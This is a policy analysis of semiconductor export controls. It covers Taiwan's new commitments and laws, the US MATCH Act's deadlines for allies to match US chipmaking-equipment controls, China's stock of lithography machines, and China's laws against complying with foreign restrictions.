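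- adopt further measures to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing items from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
- align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule on semiconductors;
- set up both administrative and criminal enforcement against violations and smuggling;
- begin legal reforms to allow catch-all controls for national security, beyond weapons of mass destruction, and controls on intangible technology.

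Taiwan has agreed in writing to follow the US export control system in general, including future changes. Japan and the Netherlands have made no comparable public promise.

Taiwan can't directly copy the foreign direct product rule, because the rule extends American jurisdiction. The wording about aligning with it is loose, and could mean controlling the same goods under Taiwanese law or punishing people in Taiwan for breaking the American rule. Kung's remark that some of Taiwan's controls "will correspond to American ones" suggests the first reading.

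The language on the US Entity List is softer still, since Taiwan must consult regularly "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with listed companies but doesn't have to list any of them itself. Article 5.2 also sets no deadline, although the same agreement gives Taiwan six months to accept American approvals of medical devices. Under the article, Taiwan gets no concession on export controls in return, such as a place among the 33 exempt countries.

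In return, the United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan “Agreement on Reciprocal Trade”?* (2026). The agreement needed approval from Taiwan's legislature, where the institute expected a hard fight. The main opposition party objected to parts of it, mostly over food safety and competition from American imports. Disputes about pork and cars could therefore hold up the export control commitments in the same agreement. The ministry has still cited those commitments as a reason for new chip controls, which it can issue under Article 13 whether or not the agreement takes effect.

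### Moving Taiwan's own technology abroad

Taiwan guards its manufacturing methods more strictly than its finished chips. In 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to punish people who steal or leak core-technology trade secrets for the benefit of China or other foreign forces. The maximum penalty is 12 years in prison or a fine of NT$100 million ($3.37 million at the time), Taipei Times (2022) reported. That fine is more than 30 times the maximum for illegal transshipment under the Foreign Trade Act.

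The law covers technologies whose loss would significantly damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). Attempted violations are also punishable. The 2022 amendments also barred employees in key industries from traveling to China without permission. As in South Korea, the government acts most firmly when national security and the interests of the country's largest companies coincide.

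Technology can leave Taiwan through theft, but a company can also move it openly by building a factory abroad. Taiwan has introduced new screening of outbound investment, as Shen explains in *A tougher regulatory framework*, and the February trade agreement requires Taiwan to keep such a system. Any equipment for TSMC's existing factory in Nanjing must also comply with US rules, much like equipment for the Korean factories in China.

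The February 2026 additions to the control list included process technology for gate-all-around transistors. A company that wants to share that technology abroad must now consider Taiwan's licensing rules, even if it is sending the technology to a friendly country.

Those rules are less certain to work for technology sent by email or carried in an engineer's head. Lin told the hearing that current legislation doesn't expressly cover intangible technology and software. In practice, the ministry controls them through lists it copies from international groups, and he warned that this may exceed the powers the legislature gave it. A defendant could argue this in court. This legal doubt also explains why Washington asked for legal reform on intangible technology and software, whereas a ministerial notice would be enough for chips.

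### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Taiwan has stronger reasons than Japan or South Korea to give Washington what it wants. Unlike them, it has no defense treaty with the United States, but it depends on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. TSMC's largest customers are American, and the United States can raise tariffs on Taiwan's goods or tighten the rules on its companies. In November 2026 BIS warned that it might add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

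Because of this dependence, Taiwan has made commitments faster than it has written rules. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Taiwan's leaders have been uncomfortable about restricting an industry that has given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market. They must also expect a reaction from Beijing, which condemned the listing of Huawei and SMIC.

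Wang Guo-chen, another researcher at the Chung-Hua Institution, told the hearing that Taiwan need not fear Chinese economic pressure. He argued that China's threat to withhold rare earths has limited force, because its own provinces rely on exporting them, and that China buys few Taiwanese farm products. His argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for particular companies. Wang also warned Taiwanese businesses in China to watch for security reviews and for orders that forbid them to comply with foreign restrictions. A company with a factory there might have to break either Chinese or Taiwanese law.

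For AI chips, this is a weak reason to delay a ban because Taiwan would lose little legitimate trade, although Chinese retaliation could cost more than the lost sales. It is a much stronger reason for caution when the goods are ordinary chips, materials and parts.

Even with a good law, Taiwan's agencies would find enforcement difficult. The ministry listed several problems for the hearing. High-performance chips are small and valuable, so they are easy to hide, and the same chip may go into a consumer product or an AI system. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad without importing anything. Many small Taiwanese exporters have no internal system for checking their customers. Allied countries also enforce their rules unevenly, which leaves weak points along routes like the one through Japan and Hong Kong.

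Liu Meng-chun expects the new controls to be largely a signal to allies that Taiwan is cooperating, and enforcement to fall short. That may be too pessimistic, because Taiwanese investigators seized about 50 servers and brought charges even without a law written for the purpose. But the ministry will have to check far more shipments once chips and servers need licenses, and its plans so far deal mostly with which goods to control.

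## The MATCH Act: a deadline for allies to adopt US equipment controls

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allied governments a fixed period to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules to exports from any country that had not. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill in the House on April 2, 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a companion bill soon after.

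Congressional leaders have since agreed to include the MATCH Act in the annual defense bill, which gives it a good chance of becoming law. As of December 4, 2026, they had not released the final text. The published versions differ on how much time allies would get to adopt the controls, which machines they would have to restrict and how strictly they would have to review license applications.

### A ban on machines and a cutoff of factories

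Baumgartner's original text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would ban sales of certain machines to anyone in China and sales of almost anything to certain Chinese factories. It would apply the same restrictions to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

The ban on machines would apply whatever the buyer makes. The bill names all immersion lithography machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Dutch officials can now license an NXT:1980i for a Chinese factory that makes simple chips, but under the bill they would have to refuse. The bill also names machines for cobalt deposition, through-silicon vias and cryogenic etching, which cuts deep holes in a very cold wafer and is useful for making NAND. Officials would have to add any other machine or component that no Chinese company makes in high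 volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's.

The factory cutoff would cover many more goods, including ordinary pumps and valves. It would apply to every Chinese-owned factory in China that makes advanced chips. It would also apply to all the factories of SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, even factories that make only simple chips. Chinese toolmakers would lose their supplies too.

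A Chinese chipmaker can currently order a machine for an older factory and move it to an advanced one. The sponsors want to prevent this by restricting whole companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* adds that the ban would automatically cover a subsidiary created next year. The Affiliates Rule had a similar purpose. BIS could suspend that rule during trade talks, but it could not suspend a statute in the same way.

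The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. Tokyo Electron would need a license to repair its machines at an advanced Chinese factory, and under the April text officials would have to deny the license. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the current difference between allied and American servicing rules a major gap.

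### From enactment to US action

Talks with allies would begin as soon as the bill became law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later lengthened the timetable in a substitute text, and Baumgartner kept the longer timetable in an amendment he offered to the defense bill in June.

| Step | April bill | Committee substitute and June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies identify the machines and factories to control | Day 60 | Day 90 |
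| Agencies tell Congress how the talks are going | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Agencies certify that all allies have complied, or list those that have not | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Latest date with an extension | Day 240 | Day 300 |

If the President signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the April version would give allies until May 31, or August 29 with the extension. The House's later versions would give them until August 29, or October 28 with the extension.

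The deadline would apply to every "allied supplier country", meaning any country that produces the relevant equipment and is outside the restricted group. The bill counts components as equipment, so Germany probably qualifies because its companies make optics and lasers for ASML. South Korea would qualify if any of its toolmakers' products met the definition. Officials could give Congress an unqualified certification only if all of these countries had complied.

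Officials could extend the deadline once. They would have to certify that the delay served US national security even though China might use it to stockpile machines, and that at least one ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" toward equivalent or stricter controls. They would also have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

Stockpiling is a serious risk on either timetable. China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate it could buy another 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days or 74 in 300 days, provided ASML could deliver them and the Dutch government licensed them.

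If an ally missed the deadline, Commerce would have to extend US jurisdiction to that country's equipment, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. Later House versions of the bill mention removing exemptions for allied countries, which would end the arrangement that lets Japan and the Netherlands license most of their own equipment. A Japanese etching machine bound for SMIC would then need both US and Japanese licenses.

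Commerce could also restrict the American parts that foreign machines need. The later versions of the bill list deep ultraviolet light sources among the components officials must consider. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes these in San Diego, so they are already under US jurisdiction.

Repairs by foreign engineers would be harder to stop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the committee's text, suggests that BIS "clarify" an existing rule known as General Prohibition 10. That rule forbids anyone to service an item they know was exported in violation of US controls. It fits a smuggled machine well, but not one that ASML delivered lawfully in 2022. BIS would probably need another legal argument to stop a Dutch engineer from repairing the lawful machine without American parts, and ASML could challenge that argument.

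All three House texts also set a date for officials to certify or list the allies, but no separate date for the regulations that would then extend US jurisdiction. An administration that didn't want a dispute with the Netherlands could list the country on time but take months to write the rules.

The Senate version may allow more delay. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), Commerce would have to act only once diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially undermine national security. Officials could avoid acting by declining to reach those conclusions.

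An ally that adopted matching controls later could ask the United States to lift its own. If the ally then weakened its controls, Washington would have to reimpose the US ones within 60 days of determining that it had done so. The committee added that a government can weaken its controls by how it handles license applications, so Japan could not satisfy the law by listing a machine and then approving most sales. The current exclusion of 33 countries has no such condition.

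ChinaTalk describes the bill as carving export controls "into stone". That overstates it, because all three House texts would expire after five years.

### What changed between April and June

Baumgartner's amendment to the defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), closely follows the committee substitute. The April bill was stricter in several ways.

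| | April bill | Committee substitute | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline and extension | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales of listed machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | License required | License required |
| Cryogenic etching machines | Named | Not named | Not named |
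| Chipmakers covered as companies | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under US controls | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under US controls |
| Existing foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Removing Huawei's and Hua Hong's names would only partly help the two companies. Any of their factories that made advanced chips would still lose its suppliers, because it would meet the general definition. Their factories for simpler chips would escape the cutoff but still could not buy the machines banned throughout China.

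The substitute covers everything in ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002, which include many etching and deposition machines, as well as equipment and parts for which the United States or an ally already presumes denial. This is broader than Tom's Hardware reports; it says that dropping cryogenic etching left lithography machines as the only equipment under a countrywide ban. Officials could also put cryogenic etching machines back on the list if they found that China had no comparable product. The June amendment keeps the two ECCNs and the immersion machines but no longer automatically includes everything else already under a presumption of denial.

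Both later versions identify immersion machines by reference to ECCN 3B993 but omit one of its technical parameters, apparently the overlay range. If so, the ban would still cover immersion machines of any precision, as the April bill did.

It is less clear how far the House softened the restrictions on servicing. The operative clauses require a license but do not require officials to deny it. However, the agencies must also certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the preceding item in the list refers to a presumption of denial. A court or a future administration could read that presumption into the servicing rule.

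The June amendment also makes some concessions to allied governments. US officials would have to consult allies when choosing which machines to control, and could submit certifications to Congress confidentially. Japan and the Netherlands could then tighten their controls without a public American document showing that they had done so under a deadline. That would suit both governments, which say their controls are not aimed at any particular country.

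The Senate kept the shorter timetable in its own amendment to the defense bill, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article opposed to the measure, so allies do not yet know whether they would have five months or eight.

### Factories in China owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

All three House texts exempt a factory in China if it exists on the day the bill becomes law and a company based outside the restricted countries continues to own and operate it. Samsung's factory in Xi'an, SK Hynix's factories in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC's factory in Nanjing seem to qualify. The exemption also applies to the controls that allies must adopt, so Japan would not have to block the export of a deposition machine to Samsung's Xi'an factory.

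The exemption would spare these companies' factories only from the bill's mandatory license denials. BIS could still refuse to license American tools for expansion or upgrades at Dalian, as it does now.

SK Hynix's empty second building at Dalian could cause a new dispute. The company would argue that the factory existed when the law took effect. BIS could answer that a cleanroom without production lines is not yet a fabrication facility, or that the building is a separate facility. None of the texts defines when a factory begins to exist. A factory that Samsung started building in 2027 would clearly not qualify, and neither would an existing one once sold to a Chinese buyer.

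Besides the five chipmakers, the April bill also covered any company with a joint venture, joint research agreement or technology transfer agreement with one of them or with a Chinese toolmaker. The exemption did not apply to this part of the definition, so foreign owners could still be covered. If SK Hynix had tested a new machine with a Chinese toolmaker under a research agreement, its factories might have lost access to American, Japanese and Dutch supplies. The committee removed that wording, which is probably the most valuable change for the Korean companies.

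### How many immersion machines China has

Supporters of the bill focus on lithography because it is the step for which China depends most on foreign machines. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, told Congress that every chip made by companies like Huawei, and all the high-bandwidth memory for AI, depends on ASML's immersion machines. It also said that Chinese companies stockpile machines licensed for simple chips or divert them to advanced production lines.

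*DUV Immersion Lithography*, a 2026 paper by Nick Brown, a co-founder of the US think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, gives the most detailed estimate of China's purchases. Brown told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that China imported about 90 machines a year in 2024 and 2025, close to two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. He valued them at more than $10 billion. That figure must cover both years, because 180 machines at his price of $60 million to $80 million each would cost $10.8 billion to $14.4 billion.

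A House committee reached a similar result using information about the toolmakers. It found that 70% of ASML's immersion machines went to China in 2024, up from 26% in 2022, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025).

Estimates of the total stock are also fairly close. IO+ gives more than 300 machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340, more than twice the number at the end of 2023. Subtracting Brown's 180 imports from 340 leaves 160 for the end of 2023, which is consistent with the stock having more than doubled. But this calculation doesn't count any machines delivered in 2026, so the true total is probably higher.

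Chinese chipmakers use these machines to print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, so each wafer spends longer in the machines. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC must therefore process twice as many wafers as a normal factory to get the same number of working chips. Further imports would let chipmakers compensate for poor yields by running more machines, although critics take the low yield as a sign that China is near its limit. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with these tools.

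### What a cutoff would do to Chinese AI computing power

Brown estimated how many AI chips China could make if lithography were its only constraint. He assumed that China would learn to make its own etching and deposition machines, but would not make large numbers of adequate immersion lithography machines until sometime in the 2030s.

In Brown's scenario without further imports, China moves every machine it already has to its most advanced factories and makes only AI chips with them. Even then, China would produce only about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035. No government would give up all its other chips, such as those for phones and cars, so this estimate is close to an upper limit. Brown's conclusion depends mainly on his forecast for Chinese lithography. If China could mass-produce good immersion machines by 2029, an import ban would delay China by only a few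 years.

In the other scenario, China keeps importing machines at the 2024–25 rate. Brown said China could then approach or reach parity with the United States in about ten years if US production growth also tapered off, Chinese production accelerated and China gave priority to AI. He didn't give this a probability. He also objected to using parity as the test, because he considers the size of the American lead more important than whether China overtakes the United States.

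Imports alone would not bring China to parity with the United States. Buying 90 machines a year for ten years would raise China's stock from 340 to 1,240, about 3.6 times as many. If the present stock allows a tenth of American output, 1,240 similar machines would allow a little over a third. Faster machines, better yields or slower American growth would have to make up the rest. Chinese purchases have also fallen as a share of ASML's sales since 2024. The scenario is a useful warning about what the present rules permit rather than a forecast.

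The starting gap is large. Aqib Zakaria, who co-hosted the interview, put China's stock of domestically designed AI chips at about one million H100 equivalents in October 2026, compared with more than 30 million in the United States. He estimated that Chinese companies could use almost another million through data centers in Southeast Asia. He stressed that all such numbers are hazy.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that the machines already in China are the greater concern. It concludes that they can almost certainly print millions of high-end chips. This is compatible with Brown's estimate, since China could make millions of chips a year and still be far behind. But it means a ban on new sales would leave a substantial Chinese industry in place. AEI therefore also wants to restrict servicing, the only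 measure that could reduce the installed machines' output, but Congress has softened the bill's servicing restrictions.

### Objections to a cutoff, and the replies

ASML and its supporters argue that the company needs Chinese revenue to pay for research. According to IO+, up to $9 billion in annual sales is at risk, far more than the service revenue alone. The Hindustan Times says Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials get a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does.

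This objection is now much weaker for ASML. The German investor site Aktiencheck's *ASML Aktie* reports that the company expects 2026 revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion, well above its January forecast, and expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. It could therefore sell some of the production meant for China to other customers. But those customers mostly want EUV machines, and ASML can't instantly convert an immersion line to make them. It also can't move its maintenance work in China to other customers. A cutoff would hurt Tokyo Electron more, especially if officials listed many older etching and deposition machines.

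Another objection is that a ban would lead China to replace foreign machines faster. Zhang reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The main effect of a ban could be to guarantee those suppliers more customers.

John Moolenaar, the House China committee's chair, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push foreign companies out anyway. Chinese suppliers' share grew while China was still buying foreign machines in record numbers, which gives his argument some support. But Bernstein's figure covers all types of tool, and China has made little progress in lithography so far. According to Tom's Hardware, nobody has confirmed that the best immersion machine from the Chinese company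 SMEE is in production use. The objection is therefore much weaker for immersion lithography than for simpler machines.

A cutoff could also raise the price of ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and factories need immersion machines to make them. The Hindustan Times argues that China could not expand production without new machines, and that supplies of older memory chips would tighten too.

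The ban would stop output from growing, but existing production could continue as long as the installed machines kept working. Foreign-owned factories in China could still buy equipment, and companies elsewhere could expand, though probably at a higher cost. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to spare equipment for older chips, according to Amuse on X. But a machine good enough for 28-nanometer chips can also make 7-nanometer ones through repeated exposures, so an exemption for older chips would depend on inspecting how Chinese factories used the equipment. The policy would probably raise consumer prices, but nobody in the debate has published a convincing estimate of how much.

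The last technical objection concerns machines that ASML can no longer maintain. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by the Hindustan Times, expects these machines to go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to develop lithography. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

China has had hundreds of these machines for years and could already have dismantled a few. It would lose less by doing so under a servicing ban, because a broken machine is of little use in production. The ban would also put experienced engineers on the job market. Copying the machines would still require optics and light sources that Chinese suppliers have struggled to make. Because the prediction comes from one anonymous expert, it is a reasonable argument for caution about a total servicing ban but a weak one for continuing to sell new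 machines. A license requirement would let officials allow repairs they considered harmless.

Some opponents accept the bill's aim but want to leave the decision to the President. Amuse on X imagines the Dutch prime minister offering to stop servicing ASML's best machines at several advanced factories at once, in return for case-by-case licensing of older ones. The President might think this is a good deal, but the bill could prevent him from accepting it unless it matched American controls. SEMI, the equipment industry's association, also urged senators to reconsider on October 16, together with the National Foreign Trade Council and the National Association of Manufacturers. They warned that technical definitions written into law would become outdated.

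Supporters can point out that Washington has had this flexibility since 2022. It obtained Dutch and Japanese controls on many machines, but years of requests produced no general limit on servicing. Moolenaar's investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. The increase shows how much equipment the negotiated controls allowed through, though it cannot be read simply as allied companies taking over American business, because three of the five suppliers are American.

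### How allies and toolmakers have responded

The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. During a visit to Beijing on November 25, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," according to a Reuters report quoted by Zhang. He said the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The Ukrainian outlet UA.News, citing Politico, reports that Jetten considers the bill unnecessary because rules and agreements already exist, and that he has promised to write to Congress. The Dutch trade minister has said the government will ask the Trump administration not to enforce the bill if it passes.

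The European Commission objects mainly to the bill's method of imposing controls on allies. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said on November 30. Germany has a direct interest because the bill could affect two ASML suppliers, Zeiss (optics) and Trumpf (lasers). No separate German government statement on the bill appears to have been reported.

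Japan and South Korea have been much quieter in public than the Netherlands. No official statement on the bill from either government appears to have been reported, so their positions are uncertain. Japan has at least as much reason to object as the Netherlands, since the ban would cover Nikon's immersion machines and many of Tokyo Electron's products, and the restrictions on servicing would require powers that Japan has never used for commercial chipmaking. South Korea's interests are more mixed. The exemption protects its companies' existing factories in China, and a ban on supplying YMTC and CXMT would weaken their main Chinese competitors. Its toolmakers would lose customers, but many of their sales already need US licenses.

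In July, China denounced the proposal as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its State Council had issued regulations in April that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its substitute in April, 36 to 8. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy each year and almost always passes. In June a coalition that included the advocacy group FDD Action urged congressional leaders to add five export control measures to the defense bill (FDD Action, *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had cleared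 only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

On November 12, the Republican chairs of three House committees called for the MATCH Act's inclusion.

Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the decisive approval on December 3. He had not signaled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks who said Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. The MATCH Act would go into the defense bill with two other measures, one restricting chip sales and the other requiring ways to track exported chips.

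Eastland's sources described the changes to the three bills as minimal, but one directly affects ASML and Tokyo Electron. The two companies would need American permission to service restricted machines, instead of being banned from servicing them. This is closer to the House's later versions than to the April bill. It does not settle the deadline, the exact list of machines or whether officials would review servicing applications with a presumption of denial.

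Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill, and the President has to sign it. Jetten plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. European officials told Politico they expected the final vote before the holiday recess and feared they would not make their case to Congress in time.

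## Obstacles common to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have weaker legal powers over chip exports than BIS does. The table updates the comparison in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, CSIS, 2025) with later changes.

| Kind of control | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
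| List-based | Can add items alone, and has done so since 2023 | Since August 2024, can add items that a smaller group of countries controls | Can add items by ministerial notice, but had not listed AI chips by November 2026 |
| End-user | List of 835 foreign organizations of weapons concern | Denial list that follows UN Security Council sanctions | More than 11,660 names, including Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
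| End-use | Weapons of mass destruction and, more broadly since October 2025, conventional weapons | Weapons of mass destruction, missiles and conventional weapons | Weapons of mass destruction; Taiwan has promised Washington a wider version |
| Services | Weapons of mass destruction only | Weapons of mass destruction only | None in its export control law |

BIS uses all four kinds of control against advanced chipmaking in China, but the three governments can come close to matching only the first. Allen and Goldston also found that no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so an allied company can often escape its own government's controls by making the product in another country.

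South Korea's Foreign Trade Act used to tie the country's control list to the four international export control groups, which add items by consensus. An August 2024 amendment also allows the list to include items controlled through "equivalent" multilateral cooperation, which could include an informal deal such as the one between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. By March 2025 the government had not used the new wording for chips or chipmaking equipment, but it can no longer easily argue that the law prevents it from doing so.

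The gap in services controls matters even when nobody travels to China. An August 2024 study by a Taiwanese government-funded institute, cited by Allen and Goldston, found that the Chinese company Bitmain had engineers in Taiwan working for it remotely. Bitmain combined their expertise with TSMC's manufacturing and ASE's packaging to build controlled AI chips. Taiwan's limits on travel to China could not have stopped this because the engineers stayed in Taiwan.

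### Who expects incomplete compliance, and why

Allen and Goldston argue that effective controls need authority (legal powers), capacity (money, staff and technology) and will. They conclude that US allies already have most or all of the authority they need, so they expect the main shortfalls in capacity and will. Some of their evidence comes from allied officials, who said that after Russia invaded Ukraine they had used existing laws to impose restrictions that they had previously thought would require new ones.

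This conclusion fits Japan well, since METI has already controlled equipment on its own and Japan has used sanctions to ban exports to named Chinese organizations. It is too generous for Taiwan, where the ministry can list chips by notice but needs the legislature to raise the penalties and settle the doubts about technology sent by email.

Former US officials quoted in the CSIS study said the lack of will arose because allied governments did not really understand why Washington was imposing controls specific to China and saw no common security justification for them. American officials have not always made a persuasive case to allies. In December 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had to make sure that China couldn't simply buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe, which explains why the United States needs its allies but not what they would gain.

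Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a related argument about the MATCH Act from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. It argues that the bill needs allies that share Washington's view of the threat, and that Europe's main security problem is Russia. The allies it says the bill needs include Japan. South Korea is closer to the European case because its most immediate threat is North Korea, but the think tank's explanation doesn't apply to Japan or Taiwan, which both fear Chinese military action. Even a government with that fear can doubt that a cleaning machine for 28-nanometer chips makes much difference to China's military.

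The commercial reason is strongest for South Korea. According to Allen and Goldston, about 60% of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China in 2022, including foreign companies such as Apple that assemble their products there. Allen and Goldston attribute Seoul's hesitation to its dependence on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation. Lee blames Washington's demands on Korean companies more. South Korea's dependence on China has eased somewhat, and in 2023 the United States overtook China as its largest export market.

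In the first three quarters of 2024, China bought about half of the chipmaking equipment that Japan sold. A ban on these sales would badly hurt a few Japanese companies, whereas a trade dispute with China could hurt much of the South Korean economy.

Most of these analysts think Washington can change the outcome. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that it must get its partners to help keep chipmaking machines from China. This assumes that the partners can be persuaded, which is more plausible for restrictions on a few advanced machines than for a ban on supplying whole companies.

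### China's laws against complying with foreign controls

Allied companies also have to consider Chinese law. Since 2020 China has built up laws that punish companies for applying other countries' restrictions, along with export controls that it can use in retaliation.

| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking rules, January 2021 | Allow orders against complying with foreign laws that stop Chinese parties from trading with third countries | In force |
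| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | Allows countermeasures, and lawsuits against anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign restrictions | In force |
| Rare-earth licensing, April 2025 | Requires a license for each export of seven elements | In force |
| Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Add five elements and cover foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
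| Decree 834, 2026 | Sets up a system for identifying and responding to supply chain risks | In force |
| Decree 835, 2026 | Lets the government declare a foreign measure improper and forbid everyone to apply it | In force |

China's 2021 blocking rules address foreign laws that keep Chinese parties from doing normal business with companies in third countries, as Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains. A US rule that stops a Korean toolmaker from supplying SMIC closely fits that description, unlike an ordinary US ban on American exports, which involves no third country.

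The two State Council decrees of 2026 mostly organize and extend these existing powers, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *China introduces new State Council decrees on supply chain security* dates Decree 834 to March 31. Law firms disagree about whether China issued Decree 835 on April 7 or April 13. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), the official announcement, appeared on April 13 and says the rules take effect on publication.

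Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that Decree 835 works in stages. The Ministry of Justice first decides whether a foreign measure is improper, considering international law, the foreign country's connection to the conduct, and the harm to China or to Chinese companies. The ministry has wide discretion because it may also consider any other factor it thinks relevant.

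Once the ministry has identified a measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Officials can summon a company, tell it to change its conduct and issue a prohibition order against it. They can also put foreign companies on a Malicious Entity List. A listed company may face frozen assets in China, fines, visa refusals and bans on trade and investment. The penalties can extend to other companies that it controls or helps to run. A Chinese customer can also sue for its losses.

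China has used these powers cautiously so far. On May 2, 2026, its Commerce Ministry issued the first blocking order against US sanctions, forbidding Chinese companies and citizens from complying with American measures against five refiners accused of trading in Iranian oil. The order did not concern chips, and it relied on the 2021 rules rather than Decree 835. It is evidence that Beijing is willing to use its blocking laws, but not yet that it will use them against a Japanese toolmaker or TSMC.

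### A company that cannot obey both governments

Suppose a Korean toolmaker has agreed to sell SMIC $20 million of machines covered by the US foreign direct product rule, and BIS refuses the license. Suppose also that the Chinese government has declared the rule improper.

If the company ships the machines, BIS can fine it up to twice their value, or $40 million. BIS could also put the company on the Entity List, which would cut off its supply of American parts. If the company cancels the sale, SMIC can sue it in a Chinese court, and Chinese officials can add the company to the Malicious Entity List.

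The American refusal may not be a valid defense for the company. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* warns that a foreign company may be unable to justify ending a business relationship by citing its duties under an "improper" measure. The decree lets Chinese companies and individuals ask the Ministry of Justice for permission to comply with a foreign measure. The toolmaker's subsidiary in China might qualify, but the parent company in South Korea has no obvious way to apply.

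The conflict is less direct when the company's own government forbids the sale. If South Korea refused an export license for a machine, it would be regulating exports from its own territory, and China would find it harder to call that extraterritorial. China could still retaliate under Decree 834 or through trade measures. But an allied company that fears Chinese lawsuits has some reason to prefer a Korean or Japanese rule to an American one. The allied government has the opposite incentive, because China would blame it for a domestic rule.

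South Korean companies have the most to lose from frozen assets, since Samsung and SK Hynix own large factories in China. TSMC has a factory in Nanjing, and many smaller Taiwanese companies also manufacture on the mainland. Japan's chip equipment makers have less property there, but they do have staff, customers and unpaid invoices from those customers.

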